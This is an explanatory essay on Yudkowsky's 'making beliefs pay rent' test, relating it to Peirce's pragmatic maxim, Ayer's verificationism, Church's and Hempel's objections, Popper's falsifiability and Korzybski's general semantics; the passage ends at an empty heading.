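# Making Beliefs Pay Rent: Testing Beliefs by the Experiences They Predict

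## What it means for a belief to pay rent

"Making beliefs pay rent" is a test for beliefs that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, proposed in 2007. To apply it, a person asks what they would expect to see, hear or measure if a belief were true. Yudkowsky calls the answer an anticipated experience. He compares a belief that leads to no anticipated experience to a tenant who never pays rent, and advises discarding it. The logical positivists had tied meaning to observation long before, but Yudkowsky wrote for people who wanted to catch mistakes in their own thinking.

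### Yudkowsky, LessWrong and the Sequences

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he also wrote several hundred blog posts about how people reason and how they go wrong, including one a day for about two years. Readers call the series the Sequences. The early posts appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, an online forum where those readers could continue the discussion. An edited selection of 333 essays from the series came out in 2015 as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

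Yudkowsky published the essay on paying rent in July 2007. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023), written by the site's lead moderator, lists it among the ideas that members expect one another to know, as people at a mathematics conference expect one another to know calculus. In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the series containing the essay restated standard philosophical positions, another 25% could be found elsewhere with some hard looking, and 15% was original.

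During the same years, Yudkowsky was also arguing that AI was dangerous. He had spent some years trying to interest people in the problem and had decided that he first needed to explain the basics of reasoning, which is partly why he wrote the Sequences. The LessWrong moderator likewise says that one of his ulterior motives for founding the forum was to help people think about AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing the same thing the following month, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) made the case again on the book's first anniversary.

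### The argument of the 2007 essay

Yudkowsky begins *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* with the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, because the fall makes the air vibrate. Another says no, because no brain processes anything auditory. Yudkowsky imagines the two of them walking into the forest to look. They expect to find the tree lying in the same direction. If they had left a recorder beside it, or attached an electroencephalograph (which records the brain's electrical activity) to anyone on Earth, they would also expect the same results from each device. Both are sure that they disagree, but they differ only in what they mean by "sound", and neither can name an observation that would surprise one of them and not the other.

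The dispute would be factual if the second person thought that trees fall silently when nobody is near. That person would expect a blank recording and the other would expect a crash, so playing the recording would settle the matter. The two people could use the same words in both versions of the story ("yes, it does", "no, it doesn't"), so to find out which kind of dispute it was, someone would have to ask them what they expect.

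A belief can pay rent even if it concerns something that nobody perceives directly, provided that it connects, through other beliefs if necessary, to something that somebody could observe. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the view that the only proper beliefs are expectations of experience. Nobody sees the atoms in a brick, but they exist. People infer even the floor from the light it reflects, which the retina and visual cortex process before they see anything, though this happens too quickly to feel like inference. People also need beliefs about unseen things to predict what they will perceive. For example, they use the strength of gravity to work out when they will hear a dropped bowling ball land.

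The ability to model hidden causes also lets people build sets of beliefs that don't connect to any expected experience. Yudkowsky imagines an English professor who teaches a student that the famous writer Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", and that the sign of this is the "alienated resublimation" in his books. (Yudkowsky invented the writer and both terms.) All the professor can say about alienated resublimation is that it is characteristic of retropositional thought. The student can memorise all this and pass the quiz, but gains no new expectations about the plot, style or mood of the next Wilkinsen novel. Yudkowsky calls beliefs that connect only to one another floating beliefs.

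Floating beliefs are hard for the people who hold them to notice. In a later essay, *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky returns to the literature class and points out that each of the professor's phrases does seem to have a consequence, which is the other phrase. Only someone who considers the two together will see that they imply nothing except each other. The label also appears to predict that a student who denies it in the exam will lose marks. Yudkowsky sets this prediction aside because the marks depend on what the professor believes, and the student would lose them whatever the books were like.

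However, the invented label in this example may not be meaningless. In the version of the essay summarised in a 2011 LessWrong reposting, the label was "post-utopian", and a reader can easily guess a meaning for that. Perhaps the author writes about people who once hoped for an ideal society and have given up on it. Anyone who took the word that way would expect some plots more than others. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky concedes that a term may have content even if the professor cannot define it. He suggests testing this by showing new pieces by unknown authors to many professors of literature, each working alone. If they all apply the label to the same pieces, they are detecting some feature of the writing, even if they cannot describe it. If their answers vary widely, they have more likely learned a phrase to recite. So when a person cannot immediately say what a belief leads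 them to expect, they have a reason to be suspicious of it, but it may still have content.

Yudkowsky prefers to ask what must *not* happen if the belief is true, which is a harder question. A belief that permits everything doesn't help anyone predict what will happen. He puts the question to believers in *élan vital*, a life force that was supposed to explain why living things are alive. A believer can use the life force to explain almost any fact about organisms after learning it, as the alchemists in his essay do with phlogiston and fire, but has much more trouble naming an observation that the life force would prevent.

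The probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1, so a belief that makes none of them less likely cannot make any of them more likely. Yudkowsky asks what would "definitely falsify" a belief, but few useful beliefs meet that standard. For example, neither a wet day nor a dry one would definitely falsify a forecast of a 90% chance of rain. A more usable standard is that a belief pays rent when it makes some observations more likely, and others less likely, than they would otherwise be.

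The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. If a wet pavement has a probability of 0.9 after a rainy night and 0.3 after a dry one, seeing one gives a ratio of 3 in favour of rain.

A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not help anyone choose. For the two people in the forest, every possible recording and brain trace has a ratio of 1 between their positions, and so does every page of Wilkinsen between "retropositional" and "not retropositional". The ratio also shows that a belief has to be tested against a rival, which the metaphor of rent tends to hide. If a street-cleaning lorry would also have left the pavement wet with a probability of 0.9, the wet pavement is no evidence for rain over the lorry, and a person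 who wants to know which it was can check the roofs.

### A test of disputes, a test of beliefs and a habit

Yudkowsky's essay combines a test of whether a dispute is factual, a test of whether a belief is worth keeping, and a habit of asking what experiences to anticipate before asking anything else. A person could accept any one of these and doubt the others.

The falling tree example shows that a dispute can fail the test even when the beliefs of the people in it pass. Both people accept that the air vibrated and that no brain processed the vibration. Each of those beliefs pays rent, since a recorder could provide evidence against the first and an electroencephalograph against the second. Neither person has to give up a belief; they only need to settle what they mean by "sound." This use of the test is the easiest to defend, because it requires only that people who say they disagree about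 the world be able to say where it would look different depending on who is right. Even so, Yudkowsky writes only that people who can find no such difference are "probably" arguing about labels. They may instead not have looked hard enough, or they may expect all the same events but disagree about what anyone ought to do.

Deciding which beliefs to keep is more contentious. "If a belief turns deadbeat, evict it," Yudkowsky writes, and some readers have asked why prediction should be the only acceptable rent. In *But why do beliefs need to pay rent in anticipated experiences?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant says that a belief can also bring its holder comfort, other people's approval, and greater effectiveness. These benefits are real, but they come from holding the belief and are not evidence that it is true. A patient who takes comfort in thinking that an illness has a purpose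 will get the comfort whether or not it has one. The patient's belief that the thought is comforting pays rent, but the belief that the illness has a purpose may not. The objection does show that "worth keeping" has to mean worth keeping as a description of the world. Whether to keep a belief for some other reason depends on what a person wants, and the participant suggests using accurate prediction to work out how best to get those other benefits.

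A second difficulty with eviction, which the essay does not address, is that the same sentence can float in one person's mind and pay rent in another's. Most people who believe that protons contain quarks could not name a measurement that would come out differently if protons didn't contain them. They are in much the same position as the student in the literature class, since about all they expect is that physicists will keep agreeing with the sentence. But a physicist can trace the sentence to experimental results, while the professor can trace "retropositional" only to another phrase, so the layperson would be wrong to discard the belief. A sensible version of the rule would have people ask whether anyone can connect the belief to an observation and, if someone can, hold it while recognizing that they are taking it on trust.

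The habit requires the least theory. Yudkowsky's instruction, "don't ask what to believe—ask what to anticipate", concerns only which question a person asks first. The best argument for it is that floating beliefs feel like any others. Someone who waits for a belief to feel empty before examining it may wait forever, whereas someone who asks the question every time will catch at least some of them. But people may not actually do it. In his 2015 preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky says the largest mistake in his writing was not seeing that the hard part was practising this way of thinking, more than knowing the theory. He ranks second his choice of abstract, impressive-sounding problems as examples, since people find it harder to practise on things remote from their lives. He thinks the posts helped a surprising number of readers, though not reliably. That is an author's impression, and it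 doesn't establish how much more accurate people's beliefs become when they ask about anticipation first.

Yudkowsky later moved away from the strict reading. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, he calls the question about sensory consequences "an excellent hint" that a belief may be floating, but not a hard-and-fast rule. This describes the habit well, and it is much weaker than requiring people to discard every belief that fails the test.

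### Where the test runs into difficulty

Yudkowsky supports this weaker reading with the example of a photon sent into the void between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually passes a point from which nothing can return to Earth, and after that no experiment here can test whether it still exists. Most people would still say that it does, and that anyone who claimed it had vanished was wrong. If they are right, some beliefs about unobservable things are true or false even though no observation can distinguish them from competing beliefs, and the test needs an account of how that is possible.

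Mathematics raises a different problem, because it is not obvious how anyone's experiences would differ if there were only finitely many prime numbers. No mathematician would reject the theorem that there are infinitely many for that reason. Moral beliefs raise another problem, since two people can agree on every consequence of an act and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

Another problem with forecasts about technology that does not yet exist is that the observations they predict may come too late to be useful. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, and nobody would be left to confirm that prediction. For such a belief to pay rent in time, the people who hold it and the people who reject it would have to expect different observations in the years before any such AI exists.

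## How strict the test should be: verification, falsification or expected observation

Anyone who applies the test has to decide whether to ask for observations that would prove a belief, refute it, or only make it more or less likely. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky asks at one point what would "definitely falsify" a belief, and at another only what difference of anticipation two people are arguing about. These are different standards, and philosophers had argued for most of a century over how to choose between them.

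### Peirce's practical effects

Yudkowsky has credited the idea of paying rent partly to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who set out what philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Peirce distinguished three grades of understanding a concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* uses gravity as an example. A person who walks without falling over has the first grade, and a person who can define gravity as a force that attracts objects to a point has the second. To reach the third, Peirce says, a person should consider which effects they think the thing has that "might conceivably have practical bearings". He held that their conception of those effects is their whole conception of the thing.

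He argues for this on the grounds that a belief is a habit of acting in a certain way. People act in response to what they perceive, and to bring about something else they can perceive. If two beliefs would never lead anyone to act differently, they are the same belief in different words.

Peirce applies the maxim to the wine of the Christian sacrament. Catholics hold that it is literally blood, though it keeps every perceptible quality of wine. Most Protestant churches take "blood" figuratively. Peirce argues that people can mean nothing by "wine" except something that affects the senses in certain ways, so it is "senseless jargon" to call a thing blood when it has all of wine's effects. He adds that the two sides do not disagree if they expect the same effects "here and hereafter". Since "hereafter" includes effects after death, a Catholic who expects the sacrament to change what happens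 then does disagree with a Protestant who doesn't, even though no chemical test could settle the matter.

The maxim is hard to apply to things that nobody ever tests. Peirce imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In 1878 he wrote that calling this diamond soft would not be false, only an unusual use of the word. Most people would say it was as hard as any other diamond, and Peirce later agreed. In 1905 he wrote that it really would have resisted scratching, whether or not anybody tried. Anyone who uses a test of this kind must choose whether to count only the observations people will make or also those they would make if they looked.

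### Ayer's strong and weak verification

In the 1920s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, used a similar idea to attack metaphysics. As the course text *Logical Positivism* (2008) explains, these logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is analytic (true by definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or if experience could verify it. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer made this view, called verificationism, famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He said that claims about a reality beyond all possible experience were nonsense, not just impossible to justify. One of his examples was "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress", where "the Absolute" is a name some philosophers gave to reality as a single whole.

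Ayer required only that a statement be verifiable in principle. No rocket could yet reach the far side of the Moon, but he knew what he would have to see there to decide whether it had mountains. He could think of no observation that would settle whether the Absolute evolved.

*Verificationism* (2011), a handout from a philosophy course at the University of Notre Dame, traces attempts to turn this into an exact rule. Under strong verification, a sentence has meaning only if some finite set of observations could prove it. "Arsenic is poisonous" fails this test because it covers every dose that anyone will ever take, and no finite number of cases can prove it. If the rule instead requires that observations could refute a sentence, "arsenic is poisonous" passes, but "there is at least one red swan" fails, since no number of white swans shows that there isn't a red one somewhere.

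A rule that accepts either proof or refutation counts both sentences as meaningful but still excludes "every liquid has a boiling point". Boiling a thousand liquids does not prove it. Refuting it would require showing that some liquid boils at no temperature, and there are always more temperatures to try. The rule also excludes "most ravens are black" and statements about electrons, which physicists bring in to explain what they observe but cannot deduce from it. The positivists regarded science as the model of meaningful speech, so they could not accept a rule that made so much of it meaningless.

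Ayer therefore fell back on weak verification, which requires only that some observation be relevant to deciding whether a statement is true. This is close to requiring that a belief pay rent. But "relevant" was hard to define exactly. One statement entails another if it cannot be true while the other is false. Ayer proposed that a sentence is factual if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. "This liquid is mostly water" passes because, with the premise that water boils at 100°C, it entails a boiling point that a person can check with a thermometer.

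Isaiah Berlin pointed out that Ayer had put no limit on the other premises. The sentence "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together entail "this is red", which the premise does not entail alone. Anyone can write a premise like this for any sentence, so every sentence passes.

### Church's proof

In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted the premises that the test allows. He called a sentence directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if, together with observation statements, it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail by themselves. He called a sentence indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail by themselves, provided that each premise is analytic, directly verifiable, or already known to be indirectly verifiable.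 A sentence that is neither analytic nor verifiable in either way has no factual meaning. Berlin's premise no longer qualifies, because nobody can derive an observation statement from it without first establishing whether the Absolute is lazy.

In a review published in 1949, the American logician Alonzo Church showed that the new definition fails too. Take three observation statements, none of which entails another:

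- p: the kettle is hot
- q: the window is open
- r: the clock reads noon

Let s be any sentence whatever, such as "the Absolute is lazy". Write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or", and build this compound sentence:

C = (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬s)

In words, either the kettle is not hot and the window is open, or the clock reads noon and the Absolute is not lazy. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that C and p are both true. The kettle is hot, so (¬p ∧ q) is false, and (r ∧ ¬s) must be true. So C and p together entail r. Since p does not entail r alone, C is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
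2. Suppose that C and s are both true. Now (r ∧ ¬s) is false, so (¬p ∧ q) must be true. So C and s together entail q.
3. If C does not entail q alone, then s made the difference in step 2. The only other premise was C, which is allowed, so s is indirectly verifiable.
4. If C does entail q alone, then q follows whichever half of C is true, so it follows from (r ∧ ¬s). That means r and ¬s together entail q. Since r does not entail q alone, ¬s is directly verifiable.

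So for any sentence, either it or its negation has factual meaning by Ayer's definition. "The Absolute is lazy" counts as factual under step 3, because nobody can deduce that a window is open from the time and a claim about whether the Absolute is lazy. Anyone who thinks a sentence has meaning whenever its negation does must then accept that every sentence has meaning.

### Hempel's survey and the criterion's own status

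Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher who sympathised with the positivists, reviewed their attempts in 1950 and found something wrong with each. Some of his objections use only the words "and" and "or". If observations could prove a sentence, they could also prove that sentence with "or the Absolute is lazy" added, so strong verification does not exclude claims about the Absolute. Weak verification does not exclude them either, because "this is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red" and so passes. As *Verificationism* reconstructs the argument, a meaningful sentence must be true or false. If the whole sentence is true, the Absolute is lazy. If it is false although the thing is red, the Absolute is not lazy. In both cases "the Absolute is lazy" is true or false, and so has meaning.

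Hempel also considered a rule about vocabulary, under which a sentence has meaning if someone could translate it into a language made up of logic and words for observable things. This rule excludes the Absolute. But it has trouble with words like "soluble", which, as with Peirce's diamond, describe what a thing would do in a test that may never happen, and more trouble with the theoretical terms of physics. Hempel concluded that a sentence's meaning depends on its connections with all the other statements in a language, not only with reports of observations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notes *Logical Positivism* that the successive versions of verificationism were too vague, rejected everything interesting, or let anything through. He doubts that anyone alive defends it.

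Critics also applied the criterion to itself. Under the criterion, a non-analytic sentence has meaning only if some observation could bear on its truth. It is hard to think of an observation that could bear on the truth of the criterion. If none could, the criterion is either true by definition or meaningless.

Hempel accepted that the criterion was a kind of definition. He treated it as a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", which is neither true nor false and should be judged by how well it fits clear cases and how useful it is. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar answer in *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)* (2013). He says that anybody can define a system, and that what matters is whether it picks out something worth picking out. He suggests that this one picks out the questions on which reasoning can change people's minds. In the comments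 he acknowledges that his argument may be circular, since he might praise positivism for getting rid of theology and then find that his reason for calling theology worthless is that it fails the positivists' test.

A reader named Alex Theisen objected that if "meaningless" is only short for "neither analytic nor verifiable", as the positivists defined it, then calling a sentence meaningless doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to stop discussing it or acting on it. The positivists wanted it to do that, but they need a separate argument. Theisen is right. Alexander replied that definitions can have surprising and useful consequences, as 221 × 535 = 118,235 is useful to someone buying carpet, but that doesn't supply the argument. There may be a good one, for instance that debates over untestable claims hardly ever end, though people would have to check whether they do.

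### Why a failed prediction does not identify the false belief

All these criteria test one sentence at a time. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis alone, because they need many other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to everything people believe. Ayer had already noticed part of the problem. He said that an observation can contradict a generalisation only when combined with further premises.

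A failed prediction alone may not show which of the beliefs behind it to give up. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit they had calculated using Newton's law of gravity and the assumption that they had allowed for every large planet. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law, gave up that assumption, and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and predicted a planet nearer to the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

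### Popper's falsifiability and the problem of chance

Karl Popper knew the members of the Vienna Circle but insisted that he was not a positivist. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934) he proposed falsifiability, the property of ruling out some possible observation, as a way to separate science from everything else, not as a test of meaning. He thought that metaphysical ideas could make sense and even help scientists, as the idea of atoms did for centuries before anybody could test it. He could therefore accept that "There is at least one red swan" is meaningful, though it is not a scientific hypothesis when it stands alone. People who dismiss a claim as "unfalsifiable and therefore meaningless", as some do with forecasts of AI catastrophe, confuse Popper's test for science with Ayer's test for meaning.

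Popper's standard is valuable mainly because it makes people risk being wrong. He admired Einstein for predicting how far the Sun would bend starlight, because astronomers watching the 1919 eclipse could have measured a different amount. He contrasted this with the psychological theories of Freud and Adler, whose followers seemed able to explain anything a patient did. Yudkowsky applies the same test to *élan vital* when he asks what it does *not* allow to happen.

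But claims about probability, like a forecast of a 90% chance of rain, don't rule out any outcome. Popper knew this, and suggested that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as if a theory had forbidden them. They then have to decide how improbable a result must be, and they can't go only by the probability of exactly what they saw. Each possible sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, but one of them has to occur.

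The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because neither hypothesis has to make the result impossible. Getting 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 7.5 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time as with a fair coin. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now favour the 60% hypothesis, though not with much confidence, and should toss the coin more times.

### The chocolate cake in the Sun

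After a blogger accused him of reinventing logical positivism, Yudkowsky replied in August 2008 with the essay "No Logical Positivist I". He gives the example of a claim that a chocolate cake formed in the centre of the Sun on 1 August 2008 and vanished almost at once. He can think of no experiment that would show whether this happened, but he says the claim is meaningful and almost certainly false. People understand it because they have experience of suns and cakes and know how to combine such things in space and time. They have no comparable experience to draw on when a professor calls a novelist "retropositional".

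The example of a cake in the centre of the Sun mostly fails as an argument against the positivists. When LessWrong readers revisited the essay in *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, one said that even Ayer, whose version of positivism the reader thought painfully naive, would not have called the cake sentence meaningless. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, required only that verification be logically possible. Albert Blumberg and Herbert Feigl, who introduced the movement to American philosophers in 1931, likewise wrote that a statement can have meaning even if the laws of nature prevent anyone from checking it. Observing the centre of the Sun from inside it is physically impossible but logically possible. The cake is a good counterexample only to a stricter view, which requires a test that somebody could carry out in practice.

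The example of a cake in the Sun is more useful for showing how to treat a belief that pays no rent. No one's expectations depend on whether the cake formed, so neither believing nor denying that it did pays rent directly. Yudkowsky is confident that it didn't because of his general beliefs about how matter behaves, which pay rent all the time. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that the belief that cakes rarely appear from nowhere constrains what people expect to see in future, and also implies that a cake in the Sun is very unlikely. Yudkowsky reasons in the same way about things beyond the cosmological horizon.

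At least one LessWrong member defends the strict view, despite Shalizi's remark about living defenders. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, written in reply to Yudkowsky, argues that a belief which does not constrain expectations is meaningless, with some allowance for logic and mathematics. Suppose someone describes a world nobody could ever reach or receive a signal from, then adds that it "really exists". The author has asked several people what the addition means, and none could explain it except in terms of expected experience. The author makes the same argument about our own world, saying that physicists can make all their predictions from a theory that contains electrons and gain nothing by adding that electrons exist.

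This view is consistent but hard to accept, because it makes the question of whether other people have inner experiences incoherent. The author admits that it is then hard to say why anyone should help them, and offers only the expectation that "it all adds up to normality". Most people are far surer that others feel pain than they are of any theory of meaning, so they have good reason to reject the theory first.

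### Alexander's soft positivism

Alexander had looked for a middle course in "The Power of Positivist Thinking", which he posted on LessWrong in March 2009. He imagines a being who can read the logs of the machine that runs the universe. A statement has meaning, he suggests, if it describes a state of the material universe that this being could look up. Under this test, which he calls soft positivism, the statement about the cake passes and "rights are inalienable" does not.

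Alexander also accepts vague statements such as "Google is a successful company". He reads this one as a bet that if people agreed on a test of success, Google would pass, even though it does not mean exactly that Google's revenue has grown faster than average. He once argued with his uncle about whether Democratic presidents were bad for the American economy, and they made no progress until they agreed that the question was whether average GDP was lower under Democrats than under Republicans. Alexander looked up the figures and found that it was higher under Democrats, and his uncle admitted that he had a point. Alexander concedes that there have been too few presidents to generalise from, and that a president may not affect the economy much. The figures therefore counted against his uncle's claim without showing that Democrats are good for growth.

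Nobody can read the imaginary logs, so a belief may pass soft positivism's test without changing what anyone expects. This makes soft positivism a tolerant theory of meaning but a poor guide to which beliefs are worth having. Alexander's practical advice is more modest and doesn't depend on the logs. He says people should be very careful with a statement if they refuse to restate it as something checkable, or if they draw conclusions from it that the restatement would not support. His example is "Islam is a religion of peace". Two people may agree about every war, crime statistic and verse of the Quran and still argue about that sentence, probably because they are using it to express what they like and whose side they are on. Alexander calls this a red flag, but says he isn't positivist enough to forbid such statements altogether.

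### Which objections still apply

Yudkowsky and Alexander sometimes write about what makes a statement meaningful, but a person can use the rent test without a theory of meaning, just to judge how useful a belief is for prediction. Some of the old objections do not apply to the test when it is used this way.

Berlin and Church relied on premises that nobody believes. Ayer's definitions require only that *some* permitted premise connect a sentence to an observation, and a clever logician can always write one. The rent test depends on what a person expects given what they already believe. Nobody believes Church's compound sentence about the kettle and the clock, so nobody who decides that the Absolute is lazy will begin to expect an open window.

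The trick works again when someone goes back to defining meaning. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considers the idea that a universe is a connected fabric of causes and effects. The label "post-utopian" would then fall outside the universe, because it connects only to "colonial alienation", another of the professor's phrases. One reader got around this by inventing "post-consciousness" and declaring that colonial alienation and certain arrangements of neurons jointly cause it. This connects the professor's phrase to people's brains. But post-consciousness causes nothing, so the probability of every observation stays the same. The label therefore passes a test that looks only for a connection, even though the likelihood ratio is 1.

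Hempel's point about "and" still applies. The belief that this is red and the Absolute is lazy passes the test as a whole, because a red appearance is more likely if it is true. A person can test the doubtful part by choosing a rival belief that differs only in that part. "This is red and the Absolute is not lazy" leads to all the same expectations, so the laziness adds none. Real beliefs often come in such bundles. Someone may believe that willow bark eases pain because it restores the balance of the bodily humours. If the pain goes away, that supports the belief that the bark works, but not the part about humours, unless the believer can say what else they should observe if the humours explanation is true.

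Advice does not have to be verifiable to be good, so the objection that the criterion fails its own test is much weaker if the criterion is treated as advice. A commenter on *This Territory Does Not Exist* calls verificationism self-defeating as deductive logic, but a good rule of thumb for telling which controversies people are likely to resolve. That second claim is factual and can be tested by observation. If it is true, people who ask what they anticipate should make better forecasts, or settle more arguments, than similar people who don't. Anyone who recommends the habit needs evidence of this kind.

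Duhem and Quine's point still applies when beliefs are given probabilities, but the probabilities make it easier to handle. Suppose an astronomer in the 1840s was 90% sure of Newton's law and, independently, 60% sure that there were no more large planets to find. If both beliefs were true, Uranus would keep to its calculated orbit. If either was false, suppose there was an even chance of seeing it stray. When it did stray, the astronomer's confidence in Newton's law should have fallen from 90% to about 78%, and confidence that there were no more planets from 60% to about 13%. So it made sense to look for a planet. A colleague who began with more faith in the list of planets than in Newton would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same observation, without either of them making an arithmetic mistake. Two people who want an observation to settle their argument therefore need to say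 beforehand what else they are assuming and how sure they are of it.

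## Checking words against things: Korzybski's general semantics

While the Vienna Circle looked for a rule to separate sense from nonsense, Alfred Korzybski (1879–1950) wanted to retrain people. He was a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War. He thought that people often react to words as they would to things, and that training them to notice the difference would make them saner and better at predicting what will happen. He called his system general semantics and set it out in *Science and Sanity* (1933), a book of almost 800 pages. Many of its ideas reached Yudkowsky through other writers.

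### The map and the territory

Korzybski's best-known phrase, "a map is not the territory", appears in *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics*, a paper he read to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931. He imagines a map that places Paris between Dresden and Warsaw, although Paris lies west of both. A traveller using this map to go east from Dresden to Warsaw would wrongly expect to pass through Paris. Korzybski remarks that a map's structure, meaning the relations among its parts, may or may not be similar to the territory's. He added in *Science and Sanity* that a correct map is useful because of this similarity.

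He thought the same was true of language. Words are not the things they represent, but a language can have a structure more or less like the world's. He complained that ordinary languages have separate words for things that nobody can separate in fact, such as space and time, or body and mind, and that people who rely on them make predictions that fail. He made prediction part of general semantics from the start, recommending that people make predictions in a language and check them to discover the structure of the world.

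Similarity of structure is less prominent in the version most people know. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), an essay by a map scholar, traces that version to S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor who popularised Korzybski. In 1939 Hayakawa listed three premises: a map is not the territory, a map does not represent all of the territory, and people can make maps of maps indefinitely. He left out the similarity of structure. Without it, the slogan applies equally to accurate and inaccurate beliefs. Hardly anyone confuses a real map with its territory, and the mathematician Eric Temple Bell joked in 1933 that not even the drunkest driver had tried to reach a town by crawling across the paper. Drivers need to know whether the towns will be where the map puts them.

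### Levels of abstraction

Korzybski taught with a model called the structural differential, a set of plates joined by strings, which he patented in 1925. *Consciousness of abstraction*, a LessWrong post from 2020, explains how to read it. If the model represents an apple, the parabola at the top, open at one end, stands for the apple as a physical process with more detail than anyone could list. Strings run from it to a disc, which stands for the apple that a person sees and holds. Other strings hang loose and stand for everything the senses miss. More strings connect the disc to a label, such as "apple", and that label to further ones, such as "fruit" and "food", with some detail lost at each step.

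People can keep adding labels indefinitely, because they can always talk about what they have just said. A separate disc with nothing below it represents an animal, whose ability to abstract soon reaches its limit. Korzybski urged readers to build the model and handle it so that they would feel that the levels were different objects. The LessWrong poster admires Korzybski but admits to never having done this.

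### The "is" of identity and the devices

Korzybski distinguished four uses of the verb "to be". It can be an auxiliary ("Smith is coming"), attach a quality to something ("the apple is red"), assert existence ("I am") or assert identity ("the apple is a fruit"). In the 1931 paper he calls on people to abandon only the "is" of identity, arguing that whatever anyone says a thing "is", the thing is not those words.

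His example of identity is poor. Logicians would say that "the apple is a fruit" puts the apple in a class, and nobody who says it thinks that this apple and fruit in general are the same thing. But he reasonably worried that once people have put something in a class, they tend to react to the class and stop looking at the thing.

To prevent this, he recommended several devices, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose Tom gives a colleague a lift home on Tuesday, and the colleague says afterwards, "Tom is a bad driver." The colleague saw Tom brake late at two junctions, inferred that Tom does not pay attention, and then classed him with bad drivers.

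Indexing means adding a number to a general word, so that bad driver₁ is not bad driver₂. Tom brakes late and another bad driver drinks, but the colleague has no reason to expect Tom to drink. Dating means adding a time, because Tom may drive quite differently ten years after passing his test than he did that week. The speaker adds "etc." as a reminder that there was more to see. The colleague didn't mention that Tom also signalled at every turn and kept to the speed limit. Korzybski liked "etc." so much that he used a comma followed by a full stop to stand for it.

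After this treatment the sentence becomes something like "On Tuesday, Tom braked late at two junctions, etc." The original led a listener to expect any kind of trouble on any journey, whereas this version describes what a camera in the car would have recorded, so someone could show it to be wrong. But it doesn't predict how Tom will drive on Friday, which is what a person deciding whether to accept a lift that day needs to know. The devices discourage people from generalising too far but give no guidance on how far to generalise. "Tom will probably brake late at least once on Friday" is riskier than the report about Tuesday and more useful.

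Korzybski tried to follow his own rules. Bruce Kodish's biography *Korzybski* (2014) describes him going through the manuscript of *Science and Sanity* to remove every "is" of identity. Years later a reader wrote to accuse him of leaving some in, and he spent hours checking the pages before deciding the reader was wrong.

### How the ideas reached LessWrong

Hayakawa's textbook was much easier to read. He revised *Language in Action* in 1949 as *Language in Thought and Action*, and wrote in the foreword that his "deepest debt" was to general semantics. According to Kodish, Korzybski was unhappy with the result because he thought Hayakawa had reduced a theory of how people evaluate everything around them to a theory of how they use language.

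In 1945 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* serialised A. E. van Vogt's novel about Gilbert Gosseyn (pronounced "go sane"), a hero trained in "Null-A", or non-Aristotelian, thinking. It came out in hardback in 1948 as *The World of Ā*. Korzybski read it three times and told his wife that he could not tell what van Vogt was trying to say. The novel nevertheless brought new readers to general semantics, which was most popular in the 1940s and 1950s, according to SF Encyclopedia's *General Semantics*.

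Yudkowsky was one of van Vogt's later readers. In *Skill: The Map is Not the Territory* (2012), he says he absorbed the slogan from the Null-A stories when he was young, and he credits Korzybski with inventing it. The novels also led him to try *Science and Sanity* when he was between eleven and thirteen, but he gave up very quickly. By his own account, he learned Korzybski's ideas from Hayakawa. His recollection is better evidence than the suggestion in *Consciousness of abstraction* that he must have read Korzybski himself.

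### Defining words by pointing

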